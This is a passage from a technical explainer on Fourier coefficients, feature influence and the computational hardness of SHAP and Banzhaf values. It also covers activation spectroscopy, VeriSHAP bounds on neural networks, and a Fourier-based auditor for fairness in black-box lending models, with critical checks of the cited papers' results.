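Estimating only the total influence, I(f), takes far fewer runs. O'Donnell's textbook describes a test that flips one randomly chosen position of a random input, which changes the answer with probability I(f)/n, where n is the number of positions. About 18,000 pairs of original and flipped inputs are enough to estimate that probability to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. With 1,000 positions, however, that means an error of up to 10 in I(f).

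### Hidden units as inputs

In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) apply the expansion inside the network. They take x to be the on/off pattern of the units in a hidden layer, and f to be the rest of the network, up to one output score. A large coefficient on a set of units suggests that their joint state matters to the output. This only works if the on/off pattern preserves the information in the exact activations. In their experiments every pattern corresponded to a single activation vector, though they are unsure how general that is.

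Activation Spectroscopy (ActSpec) adapts the Goldreich–Levin algorithm to find large coefficients without listing every set. The original algorithm divides all sets into those with x₁ and those without, estimates the total squared weight of each group, and discards any group below a threshold τ². It then divides the surviving groups by x₂, and so on. The weights of a ±1-valued function add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² groups in any round can have a true weight above the threshold. To estimate a group's weight, the algorithm queries pairs x and x′ that agree on the undecided inputs and are independently random on the rest. The group's weight is the average of f(x)f(x′)χ_S(x)χ_S(x′), where S is the set of inputs chosen so far.

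Reing and colleagues consider random patterns practically useless for learning how a network normally operates. They therefore set f to 0 on every pattern outside the data distribution, which makes each coefficient proportional to an average over patterns from that distribution. They illustrate a side effect of this with five inputs and four observed patterns. In all four, x₃ = x₄ = x₁x₂, x₅ is 1, and the output equals x₃. Eight sets, from {x₃} alone to all five inputs, then have the same coefficient, 1/8. Rescaled to an average over the four patterns, each of these coefficients becomes 1 and their squares add up to 8, so the limit of 1/τ² groups no longer holds. To deal with this, ActSpec checks whether a unit is correlated with any product of the units already in a set before adding it. If it is, ActSpec leaves the unit out and records it as redundant.

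The first tests used a yes/no function of four inputs with a known Fourier spectrum. Its largest coefficient is ⅝, on {x₃, x₄}, and the inputs' exact influences are ⅜, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅝. Reing and colleagues compared these influences with the importance scores from ActSpec and eight attribution methods. They used total variation distance, which is 0 when the shares of importance are identical and 1 when they are completely different.

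| Test | ActSpec | Closest other method | Furthest other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with hand-set weights | 0 | 0.079 | 0.185 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.031 | 0.105 |
| One constant input added | 0 | 0.166 | 0.475 |
| 96 noise inputs added, 1,000 samples | 0.042 | 0.246 | 0.696 |
| 96 noise inputs added, 50 samples | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

Using influence as the measure favours ActSpec, because influence is a sum of squared Fourier coefficients and the other methods were designed to measure something else. The constant input is a fairer test. It carries no information about the output, yet all eight other methods rated it important, often the most important.

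On MNIST, ActSpec picked out the inner bar of the 8 when the data contained only 0s and 8s, and pixels around the general outline of each digit when the data contained all ten. Two attribution methods selected roughly the same pixels in both cases, which Reing and colleagues consider a failure. But ActSpec's coefficients are averages over the chosen data, so they can change even when the network doesn't. In a hidden layer, the sets of units became smaller and redundancy increased with more dropout, a training technique that switches off random units. This is to be expected if dropout forces a network to keep copies of its information in small groups of units.

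The last test used RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuned to classify the emotion in a sentence. ActSpec found sets of up to four units in layer 10. These units were then changed in 6,400 sentences, with active units set to zero and inactive ones to their average value. Changing at least one of the sets altered the classification 32.4 per cent of the time, but that figure is hard to judge without the rate for randomly chosen units. In 0.96 per cent of cases, changing individual units had a different effect from changing the group. For one sentence about a horror podcast, changing unit 700 altered the predicted sentiment, but changing units 436, 700 and 744 together did not. The paper calls this preliminary evidence that the joint state matters. A Fourier coefficient on a set can detect this kind of interaction, but it was rare in this test.

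## Why exact influences are intractable even for a single artificial neuron

Random sampling gives influences with a margin of error. Devroye and colleagues calculated them exactly for the five relevant bits of each TurboAE-binary block. With many relevant inputs, exact calculation can be intractable even when the weights are known and the network is a single threshold unit, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. A threshold unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are yes, and fires if the total reaches a fixed threshold.

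### An influence is a count of subsets

Take a unit whose four inputs have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, and which fires at a total of 6 or more. The input with weight 4 is pivotal when the other three fall short of 6 on their own but reach it with 4 more, so their total must be between 2 and 5. Five of the eight subsets of {3, 2, 1} have such a total, which makes the influence 5/8. The other inputs work the same way:

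| Weight of the input | Totals of the other inputs | Pivotal window | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 2 to 5 | 5/8 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 to 5 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 4 to 5 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 5 only | 1/8 |

For any unit with positive whole-number weights and threshold t,

Infᵢ = (number of subsets of the other inputs with a total from t − wᵢ to t − 1) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

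(A negative weight becomes positive if one negates the input and raises the threshold to match, which leaves the influences alone.)

The inputs with weights 3 and 2 have the same influence. The unit fires when the weight-4 input and at least one of these two are yes, or when the three lighter inputs are all yes, so swapping the values of the weight-3 and weight-2 inputs never changes the output. Influences also depend on the threshold. At a threshold of 10, all four influences are 1/8. At 9, the unit fires exactly when the three heaviest inputs are yes, so the last input has no influence despite its non-zero weight.

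A threshold unit is monotone in every input, so its single-input Fourier coefficients and Banzhaf values are exactly as hard to compute as its influences.

### Counting partitions with a neuron

Counting subsets by their totals is hard. Number partitioning, for example, is the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. Counting the splits is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. No known method can count those solutions in time bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length.

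A fast method for exact influences would solve this counting problem too:

1. Take the numbers k₁, …, kₙ and call their total 2c. (If the total is odd, there is no equal split.)
2. Build a threshold unit with these numbers as weights. Add one more input with weight 1, and set the threshold to c + 1.
3. The window for the extra input contains only the total c. It is therefore pivotal exactly when the other inputs that are yes make up half of the total.
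4. Multiply its influence by 2ⁿ to get the number of subsets with total c. Each equal split contributes two of them, one for each half.

With the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1, c is 5 and the threshold is 6 again. The extra input is pivotal for {4, 1} and {3, 2}, the two halves of the only equal split, so its influence is 2/16.

This construction adapts a proof about logistic regression by Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2021). A logistic regression model is a single neuron that outputs a probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) instead of firing or not. They proved that even its average output over uniformly random yes/no inputs is #P-hard to compute. They set z to m · (total − c − ½), with m large enough to make σ almost a step function (around 1.4 · (n + 4) is enough).

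We pair each subset with its complement. If both totals equal c, both outputs are close to 0. Otherwise exactly one total exceeds c, and the two outputs add up to about 1. The average output is therefore very nearly (2ⁿ − P)/2ⁿ⁺¹, where P is the number of subsets with total c, and we can solve for P. The four-input unit above fires on 7 of its 16 rows, so P = 16 − 32 · 7/16 = 2, as before.

### When the weights are small

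Listing all the rows is infeasible because a unit with 100 inputs has about 10³⁰ of them. A computer that checked a billion rows a second would need about 40 trillion years.

When the weights are small whole numbers, a better method is to go through the inputs one at a time, keeping a list of how many subsets reach each possible total. The work grows with the number of inputs times the sum of the weights, so 100 inputs with weights up to 100 need at most a million additions. But if the weights have 30 digits each, the list of totals can be as long as the table it replaces.

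Computing exact influences for a single threshold unit is thus hard only when its weights have many digits. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and 8-bit weights needs at most about 128 million additions, which a computer can do easily, so the partition argument doesn't rule out computing the influences of such a neuron.

However, coarse weights do not make the computation tractable for whole networks. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. SHAP values are easy to compute for one such neuron, because its output depends only on how many inputs match the sign of their weight. They are already hard to compute for a network with a single hidden layer. The proof encodes logical formulas as networks. Each formula is made of clauses such as "a or not b or c", all of which must hold. One hidden neuron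 per clause checks that at least one of its three conditions is true, and the output neuron checks that every hidden neuron fires. Marzouk and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, but the formulas they use make it #P-hard as well.

The same network can be used to show that influences are hard to compute, provided that a neuron's output need not depend on inputs outside its clause. Suppose we add an input z with its own hidden neuron, so that the output neuron fires exactly when z is on and the formula holds. Flipping z then changes the output exactly when the other inputs satisfy the formula, so z's influence is the fraction of settings of those inputs that satisfy it.

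### Shapley and Banzhaf values as averages

Van den Broeck and colleagues also proved that, for any model whose features are independent, computing all the SHAP values of a prediction is as hard as computing the model's average output, up to a polynomial factor. It is at least as hard because the SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average. Computing the SHAP values of logistic regression is therefore #P-hard, even for uniform inputs.

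The converse needs a trick. Suppose one wants the Shapley value of feature i. Give each of the other n − 1 features its actual value with probability z/(1 + z), and otherwise draw it at random as usual. A particular set of k features is then the set held at its actual values with probability zᵏ/(1 + z)ⁿ⁻¹. Multiply the average output by (1 + z)ⁿ⁻¹, and the result is a polynomial in z:

v₀ + v₁z + v₂z² + … + vₙ₋₁zⁿ⁻¹.

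Here vₖ is the sum of the average outputs over all sets of k held features. Computing the average at n different values of z gives n linear equations, which determine all the vₖ. We solve for them twice, once with feature i held at its actual value and once with it drawn at random. For each k, the difference between the two values of vₖ is the total gain from adding i to sets of size k, and the Shapley value is a weighted sum of these gains. So 2n averages are enough, although the sum in the definition runs over 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets.

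Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, extended this equivalence to every index that weights a set of features by its size alone, as long as the empty set has positive weight. The Banzhaf value is one of these indices, and computing it takes only two averages. At z = 1 each of the other features is held with probability ½, so every subset is equally likely and there is no polynomial to work out. In the four-input unit, suppose all inputs are yes and a missing input counts as no. The unit fires on 6 of the 8 rows where the weight-4 input is yes and on 1 of the 8 where it is no. That input's Banzhaf value is therefore 6/8 − 1/8 = 5/8, which is also its influence.

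Deriving the average output from Banzhaf values is harder, because their sum has no simple relation to it. Barceló and colleagues compute the values under n different distributions and solve another set of linear equations. They also show why the condition on the empty set is needed. An index that measures only what happens when one feature is redrawn and all the others keep their actual values takes just a handful of model runs, even when the average output is hard to compute. Computing it is similar to finding which single changes would have made the model reject the loan applicant, which is always easy.

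Interactions between features follow the same pattern. An interaction index for a set of m features measures their joint effect beyond what smaller groups among them explain. With n features in total, an index that weights sets by size can be computed from (n − m + 1)(m + 1) averages, and the Banzhaf version from 2ᵐ. For a pair among 100 features, that is 297 averages, or 4 for the Banzhaf version, but even these may be intractable to compute.

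All this assumes independent features. Van den Broeck and colleagues handle missing features by averaging the model's output over the inputs that agree with the known features. Under this definition, if the features depend on one another, SHAP values can be hard to compute even for a model that just outputs one feature. Deciding whether a SHAP value exceeds a given number is NP-hard under naive Bayes distributions in which the other features are independent given the copied one. If the distribution is a dataset with equally likely rows, computing the average output takes one pass through the data, but computing SHAP values is #P-hard.

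They conclude that TreeSHAP, the widely used algorithm for decision trees, cannot be computing this version exactly. In their six-row example, the correct weights for two branches are ⅔ and ⅓, but TreeSHAP uses ½ for each. Marzouk and colleagues prove that SHAP values for trees are tractable on datasets, but they use a different definition, which redraws missing features independently of the known ones. A claim that SHAP is fast or slow for some model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

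### Models with fast exact answers

Some models have 2ⁿ possible inputs, but we can still compute their average output quickly because their structure lets us split the average into small pieces.

In a decision tree, every input ends up in exactly one leaf. A leaf reached after d questions about different inputs receives a share 2⁻ᵈ of all uniform inputs, so the average is a sum with one term per leaf. Influences take a little more work, since they ignore the sign of a change and compare two runs of the model. Fix xᵢ at yes in one copy of the tree and at no in another, then go through all pairs of leaves that the same input could reach. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most a million pairs. (The recursion that speeds up such calculations comes in the section on tree ensembles.)

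Van den Broeck and colleagues list random forests and other sums of trees as tractable too, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This holds for the score but not for a yes/no decision that compares the score with a cut-off. For example, four trees with one question each, worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and a cut-off of 6 form the threshold unit from the start of this section. Similarly, a feature's SHAP value in linear regression is its weight times the feature's distance from its mean, but adding a threshold or a sigmoid at the end makes computing SHAP values #P-hard.

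The list also includes factorization machines, which add products of features to a linear model, and d-DNNF circuits, a class of logical circuits that includes binary decision diagrams. The parts joined by an AND gate share no inputs, so their probabilities multiply, and the parts joined by an OR gate can never be true together, so their probabilities add. A single pass through the gates therefore gives the average. Computing the average is #P-hard for unrestricted lists of clauses, with an exception for formulas whose clauses overlap in a nearly tree-like way (bounded treewidth). One can rewrite any yes/no classifier as a d-DNNF circuit, but the circuit may be exponentially larger.

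The tensor trains in Marzouk and colleagues are more general. In a tensor train, each input selects one of several matrices, and the model multiplies the selected matrices to get its output. If the inputs are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so one can replace each group of matrices with its weighted average and multiply once. A threshold unit with small whole-number weights fits this form if the matrices update a list of running totals, as in the adding-up method, but large weights require huge matrices.

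Marzouk and colleagues show that SHAP values for tensor trains can be computed in polynomial time, and that with enough parallel processors the time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. Decision trees, summed tree ensembles, linear models and linear recurrent networks can be converted into tensor trains, so the result also applies to them. The input distribution can be a tensor train as well, which allows some dependence between features. Computing SHAP values is #P-hard for general tensor networks, whose parts can be linked in any pattern.

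Narrow binarized networks are also tractable in principle, at any depth. The conversion takes time proportional to Rᵂ, where W is the width and R is the largest neuron threshold. This is polynomial in R for fixed width, but the conversion can still be slow, since a width of 10 and a threshold of 50 already give about 10¹⁷.

### Exact value, relevance and estimates

The #P-hardness results concern exact values. Whether an input has any influence at all is a separate question, and its difficulty depends on the model:

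| Model | Exact influence | Is it non-zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit, weights with many digits | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| Threshold unit, small whole-number weights | fast | fast |
| Binarized network with one hidden layer | #P-hard | NP-hard |
| Clauses "a or b" without negations | #P-hard | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | fast |

The extra input in the partition argument is relevant to the threshold unit exactly when an equal split exists, and z is relevant to the binarized network exactly when some setting satisfies the formula. Deciding relevance is therefore NP-hard in both cases.

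In formulas made only of clauses like "a or b", it is easy to tell which inputs are relevant but hard to compute their influences. Every input is relevant, because when its partner in one clause is no and all other inputs are yes, it alone decides the outcome. But counting the settings that satisfy the formula is #P-hard, and computing influences is just as hard. We can show this by adding an input z and the clause "z or xᵢ" for every i. If z is yes, the original formula decides the outcome. If z is no, the new formula is satisfied only when every xᵢ is yes, a setting that also satisfies the original. So z is pivotal on every setting that satisfies the original formula except that one, and knowing z's influence would therefore give the count. Relevance is even simpler to determine in logistic regression, because any input with a non-zero weight changes the probability, however hard the average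 output is to compute.

An estimate within a fixed margin, such as 0.01, is easy for every model in the table, since the sampling bound in the previous section doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside. This doesn't conflict with the hardness results. With 100 numbers to partition, one more equal split raises the influence of the extra input by 2/2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, and no realistic sample would detect it. For ranking inputs by importance that hardly matters. It matters a great deal to someone who has to prove that an input never changes the answer. (Finding all the large Fourier coefficients is a different task again, which the section on auditing takes up.)

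### Verified bounds on neural networks

Hardness results describe the worst case, and a particular trained network may be easier. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verified SHAP* with VeriSHAP, an algorithm that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on SHAP values and narrows them until they meet.

VeriSHAP starts with all subsets of the features in one group. It then splits groups in two, according to whether a chosen feature is present or absent. For each group it uses bound propagation, a technique from software that proves properties of neural networks. Bound propagation pushes a whole range of inputs through the layers and returns a range that is certain to contain the output. A group with s decided features, r of them present, has total Shapley weight

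1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r)),

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from s. The bounds on a SHAP value are sums of these weights times the bounds on the feature's effect in each group. If the upper and lower bounds for a group coincide, VeriSHAP never has to split it again. For a linear model that happens at the first step. For networks with ReLU units, which are linear in pieces, it can happen long before the groups shrink to single subsets.

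Boetius and colleagues trained small networks on standard tabular datasets and explained ten predictions from each network, using 100 background samples to fill in missing features. The table gives median times on one GPU with 48 GB of memory. "Within 10%" means each SHAP value can differ from the midpoint of its bounds by at most 10% of the output being explained. A dash means the method ran out of memory or exceeded the 600-second limit.

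| Dataset | Inputs | Hidden layers | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact | Exact, by listing all subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 32, 32 | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s | 4 s |
| German | 20 | 8 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s | 9 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | 8 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s | – |
| Default | 23 | 64, 64, 64 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s | – |
| Auto | 25 | 32, 32 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s | – |
| Steel | 27 | 8, 8 | 37 s | 322 s | – | – |
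| BreastCancer | 30 | 32, 32 | 49 s | 322 s | – | – |
| Annealing | 38 | 32, 32 | 269 s | – | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 32, 32 | 13 s | – | – | – |

Exact values have thus been computed for 25 inputs, up from 20. This means 32 times as many subsets, but a data table with 25 input columns is still small. The number of inputs and the size of the network predict the running time poorly. VeriSHAP found no tight bounds for LungCancer, which has 56 inputs and two hidden layers of four units each, or for two other datasets with fewer than 60 inputs. The running time also depends on the type of unit. On Mushroom, exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU units and 670 seconds with tanh units, whose curve has no exactly linear part.

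Boetius and colleagues tested a convolutional network that classifies MNIST digits with 98.6 per cent accuracy. They divided an image of a 2 into an 8 × 8 grid of blocks and asked how each block affected the score for "4". There are 2⁶⁴ subsets of blocks, but VeriSHAP found the exact values in 34 seconds because the output was constant over large groups of subsets. Setting missing blocks to zero probably helped a lot. Zero is black in MNIST, and most of such an image is already black, so removing an all-black block changes nothing. A background of varied images would allow far fewer of these shortcuts.

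Sampling remains much quicker for a rough answer. On the three largest datasets with exact values, though, the popular estimator KernelSHAP ran out of memory before matching VeriSHAP's accuracy. The exact values also make it possible to check such estimators on networks with more than 20 inputs. In these checks, the newer LeverageSHAP had smaller errors than KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR, also recent, did well on some datasets and badly on others. Boetius and colleagues leave other indices to future work. The splitting scheme should also work for Banzhaf values, with simpler weights, since a group with s decided features would have weight 2⁻ˢ.

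## Auditing a classifier for dependence on a protected attribute

A regulator auditing a lender usually cannot inspect the lender's model, but may be able to submit applications and read the decisions. The hardness results for exact influences don't rule out such an audit, since the regulator only needs good estimates. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) proposes calculating these estimates from Fourier coefficients. Its method, the Active Fourier Auditor (AFA), queries a model to search for its large coefficients, then calculates three properties of the model from the coefficients it finds.

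The running example is a model that decides who can get medical insurance, based on age, income and health. Group fairness concerns whether old and young applicants get insurance at different rates. Individual fairness concerns whether similar applicants, such as two who differ only in age, get the same answer. Robustness concerns how often small random changes to an application change the decision.

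### The three properties as coefficients

The measure of group fairness here is statistical parity, the gap between the shares of yes answers in two groups. Let f be the model, with outputs ±1, and let x_A be +1 for one group and −1 for the other. Suppose first that all inputs are uniformly random. Fix x_A at +1 and average the Fourier expansion over the other inputs. Every parity function that contains another input averages to zero, so the average output in this group is f̂(∅) + f̂({A}). In the other group it is f̂(∅) − f̂({A}). The share of yes answers is half of one plus the average output, which gives

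approval rates = (1 + f̂(∅) ± f̂({A}))/2, and statistical parity = |f̂({A})|.

Two coefficients therefore give both approval rates, and one of them gives the gap between the rates. The majority-of-three lender approves 75 per cent of applicants who meet the first condition and 25 per cent of those who don't. The gap is ½, which equals the first condition's coefficient.

If a share α of applicants belongs to the first group, one can subtract the mean from x_A and divide by its standard deviation before computing the coefficient. The gap is then |f̂({A})| / (2√(α(1−α))). This formula holds even if the other features depend on the attribute.

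Ajarra and colleagues calculate the gap less directly, by solving a quadratic equation based on the probability that the model gives different answers to two random people, one from each group. The printed equation gives a gap of 2 for majority of three, although two rates can't differ by more than 1. It adds up the squared coefficients of all sets that contain A, whereas in their summary they correctly list only f̂(∅) and f̂({A}).

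Robustness involves every set. Take a random input x and make a noisy copy y by keeping each input with probability (1+ρ)/2 and flipping it otherwise. The average of yᵢ, given x, is then ρxᵢ. Since the flips are independent, the average of χ_S(y) is ρ^|S| χ_S(x), where |S| is the size of S. Multiplying the expansions of f(x) and f(y) and averaging leaves

average of f(x)f(y) = Σ_S ρ^|S| f̂(S)².

The product is +1 when the answers agree and −1 when they differ, so

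Pr[f(x) ≠ f(y)] = ½ − ½ Σ_S ρ^|S| f̂(S)².

For majority of three and ρ = ½, the sum is 3 · ¼ · ½ + ¼ · ⅛ = 13/32, and the answer changes with probability 19/64, or about 30 per cent. (Ajarra and colleagues define robustness as this probability but equate it with the sum itself. For a constant classifier, which never changes its answer, the sum is 1.)

Every set contributes, but large sets contribute little when the noise is high. At ρ = 0.3, all the sets of four or more inputs together can change the probability by at most 0.3⁴/2, or about 0.004.

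For individual fairness, only the inputs in some set L may change, so the exponent of ρ becomes the number of inputs that S and L have in common. Suppose L contains only the protected attribute A and the auditor always flips it, which means ρ = −1. Sets that contain A then count negatively and the others positively, and the formula reduces to the attribute's influence, which is the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S containing A.

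The robustness formula holds only if the inputs are uniformly random. Ajarra and colleagues want AFA to work for any data distribution, so they replace the parity functions with versions adjusted to the distribution. But even if the inputs are independent, random flips don't simply multiply an adjusted function by ρ unless each input is equally likely to be yes or no.

### Searching for large coefficients

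To find the large coefficients, AFA uses the search that Reing and colleagues adapted for hidden units. Goldreich and Levin published it in 1989, for use in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour turned it into a learning algorithm soon afterwards. Rubinfeld and Peng (2026), in *Lecture 18*, present it for an auditor who wants every coefficient of size θ or more:

1. Put all 2ⁿ sets of inputs into one group.
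2. Split the group into sets that contain x₁ and sets that don't. In later rounds, split every remaining group by the next input. After k rounds, all the sets in a group contain the same members U of the first k inputs.
3. Estimate the total squared weight of each group to within θ²/4.
4. Discard any group whose estimate is below ¾θ².
5. After n rounds, each group contains a single set. Estimate its coefficient to within θ/4, and report the set if the estimate has size ¾θ or more.

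Any group containing a coefficient of size θ has weight at least θ², so a round can discard that coefficient only if an estimate is off by more than its margin. If every estimate is within its margin, every reported coefficient has size at least θ/2.

Step 3 must avoid estimating the coefficients one by one, since an early group contains up to half of them. Write an input as (y, z), where y holds the first k inputs and z the rest, and sort the expansion by the members each set has among the first k:

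f(y, z) = Σ_U χ_U(y) g_U(z), where g_U(z) = Σ_T f̂(U ∪ T) χ_T(z).

The second sum runs over all sets T of later inputs. By Parseval's identity, the average of g_U(z)² is the weight of the group. Multiplying f(y, z) by χ_U(y) and averaging over y gives g_U(z), because all the other terms cancel. The square of this average equals the average product of two independent draws, so

weight of the group = average of f(y, z) χ_U(y) · f(y′, z) χ_U(y′).

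The auditor needs two queries per pair, with the same z and independently random y and y′. In each round, the auditor uses the same pairs for all groups.

Parseval's identity also limits the number of groups in the search, because the groups' weights add up to 1 in every round. If the estimates stay within their margins, each surviving group has a true weight of at least θ²/2, so at most 2/θ² groups survive. The next round then has at most 4/θ² groups, however many inputs remain. A group may survive because it contains many small coefficients, but later splits will separate them.

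### A lender with four inputs

Suppose a lender judges one group of applicants by income and the other by savings. Let x₁ be group membership, x₂ high income, x₃ high savings, and x₄ the possession of a landline, which the lender ignores. The answer is x₂ when x₁ = +1 and x₃ when x₁ = −1, so

f(x) = ½x₂ + ½x₃ + ½x₁x₂ − ½x₁x₃.

Set θ = ½, which puts the cut-off for a group's weight at 3/16. With exact weights, the search runs as follows, where each group is named by its members among the inputs decided so far:

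| Input decided | Groups kept (weight) | Groups discarded (weight 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | ∅ (½), {x₁} (½) | none |
| x₂ | ∅, {x₁}, {x₂}, {x₁, x₂} (¼ each) | none |
| x₃ | {x₂}, {x₃}, {x₁, x₂}, {x₁, x₃} (¼ each) | ∅, {x₁}, {x₂, x₃}, {x₁, x₂, x₃} |
| x₄ | the same four sets, without x₄ (¼ each) | the same four sets with x₄ added |

To estimate the weight of the group {x₁} in the first round, the auditor draws pairs of applicants that agree on income, savings and landline, and averages f(x)f(x′)x₁x₁′. When income and savings agree, group membership does not affect the answer, so f(x)f(x′) is 1 and the average of x₁x₁′ is 0. When income and savings differ, f(x) is x₁x₂, so the product is 1 for every pair. Each case covers half of all applicants, so the weight is ½.

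The search has to compute 22 weights here, more than the 16 coefficients it is meant to avoid computing. With 30 inputs, 27 of them irrelevant, it would compute 230 weights instead of over a billion coefficients.

By Hoeffding's inequality, 32 ln(2/δ)/θ⁴ pairs are enough to estimate one weight to within θ²/4 with probability 1 − δ. For θ = 0.1 and 30 inputs, keeping the total risk of error over all the rounds at 5 per cent takes about 4.2 million pairs per round, or 250 million queries in total. This is about a quarter of the full table. With 100 inputs, the total rises to about 900 million queries, while the full table has about 10³⁰ rows.

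### NP-complete, yet searchable in polynomial time

Ajarra and colleagues also state that finding all large coefficients exactly is NP-complete, which seems to contradict a search with polynomial running time. Their theorem, however, starts from a fixed list of inputs with the model's answers. The task is to find the parity functions that agree, or disagree, with most of this list. Finding the parity function that fits an arbitrary list best is a well-known NP-hard problem in coding theory. (Their own proof sketch rewrites the task as another hard problem, Max2Sat. That only shows the task to be no harder than Max2Sat, whereas a proof of hardness has to go in the opposite direction.)

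The Goldreich–Levin search solves an easier problem, because the auditor can choose the queries. It also allows a small chance of failure, and it may either report or omit coefficients between θ/2 and θ. An exact cut-off would require distinguishing coefficients that differ by as little as 2/2ⁿ, which would take an infeasibly large sample.

Being able to choose which applicants to query matters most, because two random applicants almost never agree on all of the last n − k inputs, and a random sample is therefore unlikely to contain the pairs needed for step 3. As Rubinfeld and Peng note, nobody knows an efficient method that uses only uniformly random samples. Ajarra and colleagues describe AFA's queries as drawn from the data-generating distribution, which is hard to reconcile with the search AFA performs.

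### Sample bounds and experiments

For group fairness, Ajarra and colleagues prove that a number of answers proportional to ln(4/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate the gap to within ε with probability 1 − δ. This is the usual rate for opinion polls, and with uniform inputs, estimating f̂({A}) from random applicants is essentially a poll because it compares the average answers of the two groups. Their lower bound on the number of answers is proportional to δ/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

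For robustness and individual fairness they claim a faster rate, √(ln(2/δ))/ε times a factor that depends on which coefficients the search finds. This can't hold in general. Suppose a classifier looks up its answers in a huge table, filled in by tossing a biased coin that gives "no" with probability q = 0.3. Two different inputs get different answers with probability close to 2q(1 − q), or 42 per cent, so an auditor who knows the robustness to within ε also knows q to about the same accuracy. Each new query reveals only one more toss, and estimating a coin's bias to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses.

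Ajarra and colleagues audited a logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron and a random forest on each of three datasets, COMPAS (risk of reoffending), Student (school performance) and Drug (drug consumption). The comparison they plot uses budgets of 200 to 1,000 queries. They averaged results over ten runs and took the value on the entire dataset as the truth. The table shows the average error in statistical parity, where "Uniform" is plain random sampling.

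| Dataset | Model | Uniform | AFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| COMPAS | Multilayer perceptron | 0.225 | 0.147 |
| COMPAS | Random forest | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| Student | Logistic regression | 0.132 | 0.030 |
| Student | Multilayer perceptron | 0.225 | 0.147 |
| Student | Random forest | 0.077 | 0.006 |
| Drug | Logistic regression | 0.254 | 0.220 |
| Drug | Multilayer perceptron | 0.116 | 0.040 |
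| Drug | Random forest | 0.127 | 0.120 |

A third method, µCAL, narrows down a known list of candidate models by querying inputs on which the candidates disagree. Such a list existed only for logistic regression on COMPAS, where µCAL's error was 0.312. AFA was slower than random sampling but faster than the µCAL family of methods.

AFA has the smallest error in every row, but the table is hard to trust. For the multilayer perceptron, both errors are the same on COMPAS as on Student to three decimals, and the same is true for the random forest, which looks like a copying mistake. The errors of random sampling are also too large to be due to chance. With two groups of equal size, the standard error of the gap is at most 0.07 for 200 answers and 0.03 for 1,000, far below 0.225. Ajarra and colleagues say that the Uniform method draws inputs from the whole feature space when measuring robustness.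 If it also did so here, it measured the gap in a different population from the one used to compute the true gap.

For robustness and individual fairness they report logistic regression on COMPAS with 1,000 samples:

| Property | Method | Error at ρ = 0.25 | Error at ρ = 0.30 | Error at ρ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Uniform | 0.033 | 0.333 | 0.299 |
| Robustness | AFA | 0.016 | 0.078 | 0.139 |
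| Individual fairness | Uniform | 0.036 | 0.309 | 0.248 |
| Individual fairness | AFA | 0.029 | 0.047 | 0.092 |

Comparing 1,000 random inputs with noisy copies would give a standard error of at most 0.016, so errors of 0.3 must have another cause. Errors this large could come from confusing the probability that the answer changes with the sum that Ajarra and colleagues equate it to. It is also unclear how much of AFA's advantage comes from the search. Even for θ = ½, the guarantee requires about 1,900 pairs to estimate a single group's weight with 95 per cent confidence, nearly four times the 500 pairs that 1,000 queries can supply.

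An auditor can estimate one attribute's influence without the search by submitting each of 500 random applications twice, changing only that attribute. The estimate is accurate to within about 0.06 with 95 per cent confidence. A list of coefficients is useful if the auditor wants to know which other inputs the attribute interacts with, or to recalculate robustness for many values of ρ.

### Equal approval rates, different rules

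The lender with four inputs would pass a test of statistical parity. It approves half of each group, so f̂({x₁}) is 0. But x₁ has influence ½, because half of all applicants would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group. The XOR classifier is more extreme, with a coefficient of 0 and an influence of 1, but no lender would use it. A lender is much more likely to judge two groups by different criteria, as in the four-input example.

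The differences between the groups cancel out in the overall approval rates. Among applicants with high income, the lender approves everyone in the first group but only half of the second. Among those with low income, it approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. The gap between the groups is therefore +½ at high income and −½ at low income, and the coefficient on {x₁, x₂} is half the difference between these gaps, or ½. An auditor can find this dependence with the search, or by testing parity separately at each income level if they already suspect that income matters.

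A lender can also exploit this after the audit. Ajarra and colleagues call AFA "manipulation-proof" for statistical parity because the model's owner can change all but two of the coefficients without affecting the audited value. But those two coefficients are both zero for a lender who approves everyone with a high income, regardless of group, just as they are for the lender above. A lender could therefore pass the audit with the income rule and then switch to different rules for different groups, and the audited parity value would still be correct.

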